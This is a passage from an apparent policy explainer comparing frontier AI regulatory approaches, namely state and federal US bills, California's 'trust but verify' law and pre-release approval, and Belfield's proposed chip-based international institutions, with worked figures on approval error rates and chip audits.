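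Federal law could also override any of the state laws in the table. FRONTIER's July text would have barred states from imposing new obligations on catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party audits or incident reporting, and its sponsors aimed the clause at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. The Senate draft would also override state AI laws. But according to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three main bills, including Representative Lori Trahan's revised version of FRONTIER, now pre-empts stronger state laws. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, describes SAFE as "a floor – not a ceiling".

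### "Trust but verify" or approval before release

California's law follows a "trust but verify" approach. Ziosi and colleagues present it as a response to an evidence dilemma, in which AI changes so quickly that regulating early may entrench a bad policy and regulating late may leave people unprotected. Because companies have much of the expertise, the law relies on them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check their claims.

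The best argument for this approach is that it can start before anyone knows what the right rules are. It doesn't require agreement on a passing score, which is the most difficult step in licensing. Each year's reports would show which tests found real problems and which kinds of incident recurred, and legislators could use them to write a better law. A company can also adopt a better method without asking permission.

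In California, however, verification is less developed than trust. SB 53 requires no independent audit and gives the state no general right to test a model. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California needs a stronger evaluation ecosystem and more information about serious incidents, and they don't want SB 53 to be the final law. Some of them have since joined organisations with a stake in the outcome, including Anthropic and the California office that receives incident reports, though this doesn't make their argument wrong.

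The case for requiring approval before release is strongest when a mistake would be permanent. Nobody can recall published weights, and an incident report about a pandemic would come too late to prevent it. Requiring approval also puts the burden of proof on the company, which has the most information about its model. It may also reduce the pressure to rush, because a company that delays a release for more testing knows its competitors need approval too.

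The cost is that the agency will block some safe models. Suppose developers submit 50 models a year, one of which is dangerous, and the agency's test catches 80 per cent of dangerous models but wrongly fails 10 per cent of safe ones. On average, it will block

49 × 0.1 = 4.9 safe models and 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 dangerous ones,

or about six safe models for every dangerous one. That could be a good trade if the dangerous model might kill thousands of people, and a poor one if it would only help people write spam. The agency would also let one dangerous model through every five years, perhaps with an official approval that made customers less careful.

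Approval therefore seems justified mainly for irreversible steps, above all publishing the weights of a model with dangerous abilities that no public model has. For hosted models, "trust but verify" could be enough for now if it included compulsory audits, real access and an emergency power to halt. California currently has too little compulsory auditing and real access.

Both approaches would miss models used only internally, such as the one most involved in the Hugging Face incident, if they applied only from release. SAFE would require tests before internal use as well. It would let the government's testing centre set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development and require human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues believe could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. To enforce such bounds, the government would need to measure capabilities consistently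 and verify compute, so SAFE depends more than the other proposals on the levers that work least well today.

Most of SAFE would take effect only after 18 months, although the emergency power would begin almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the bill's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing. Analysis by Guha and colleagues suggests that an agency might need that long to hire staff and write standards. One answer would be to require disclosure and audits during the wait, which would also give the agency evidence for its standards.

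### Belfield's four institutions

A domestic law can't stop someone from training a dangerous model abroad. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes four institutions that would use access to advanced chips to bring countries and companies into a shared system. The argument relies on the chip supply chain being concentrated. Many steps in making AI chips have between 1 and 3 manufacturers, while each of the sensitive goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59.

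The first institution is stricter domestic regulation, introduced in four phases. In the first, companies would notify the government of large training runs; later they would also submit risk assessments, and they might eventually need approval before starting a run. In the second, they would strengthen their security. In the third, large data centres would send auditors anonymised reports on chip use. In the fourth, regulators could use independent tests to decide whether to authorise a release. A company that refused to take part would lose the right to accumulate enough chips for a frontier run.

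Auditors could check the data centres' reports by sending cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that was secretly busy with a training run would fail to answer in time. If a tenth of the chips that a data centre had declared idle were in use, 30 random challenges would have a

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96 per cent

chance of hitting at least one of them. The auditor would learn whether a chip was busy but nothing about its work, which would protect trade secrets.

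The second institution is an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would promote research, share the benefits of AI and monitor safeguards. Belfield expects it to grow out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes, first by running joint evaluations and later by inspecting data centres. Countries without frontier developers would have little reason to accept inspections if they were not promised a share of the benefits.

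A Secure Chips Agreement, loosely based on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would give the agency leverage by allowing only countries with certified domestic regulation to import the most advanced chips. Members would start with a registry that gave each chip a unique identity, then add random audits and, later, security features on the chips.

The fourth institution is a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies to carry out frontier training runs at secure facilities. Belfield's case for it depends partly on cost. If earlier trends continued, a training run in 2030 might use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. A chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40 per cent of that speed, completes about 3 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, so the run would need more than 60 million such chips. Few companies or countries could afford that alone.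 Belfield also argues that a joint project could be safer and more legitimate than separate projects run by technology companies or individual governments.

The partnership is the most questionable of the four. Governments that owned the leading AI project would also regulate it, and might be reluctant to halt their own model or publish an unfavourable audit. Outsiders such as China could see the partnership as an attempt to dominate AI, although Belfield includes agreements with adversaries as a final phase.

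Belfield acknowledges that the proposals would be much less compelling if scaling stopped working, algorithms became much more efficient or developers learned to distribute training widely. Belfield also thinks the institutions could take years or decades to build, but by Ansari's estimate the leverage over chipmaking may not last that long. President Biden's executive order, one of the foundations Belfield started from, is no longer in force. The chip registry looks like the best place to start, because it needs no new hardware and would help enforce export controls even if countries never agreed on an international agency.
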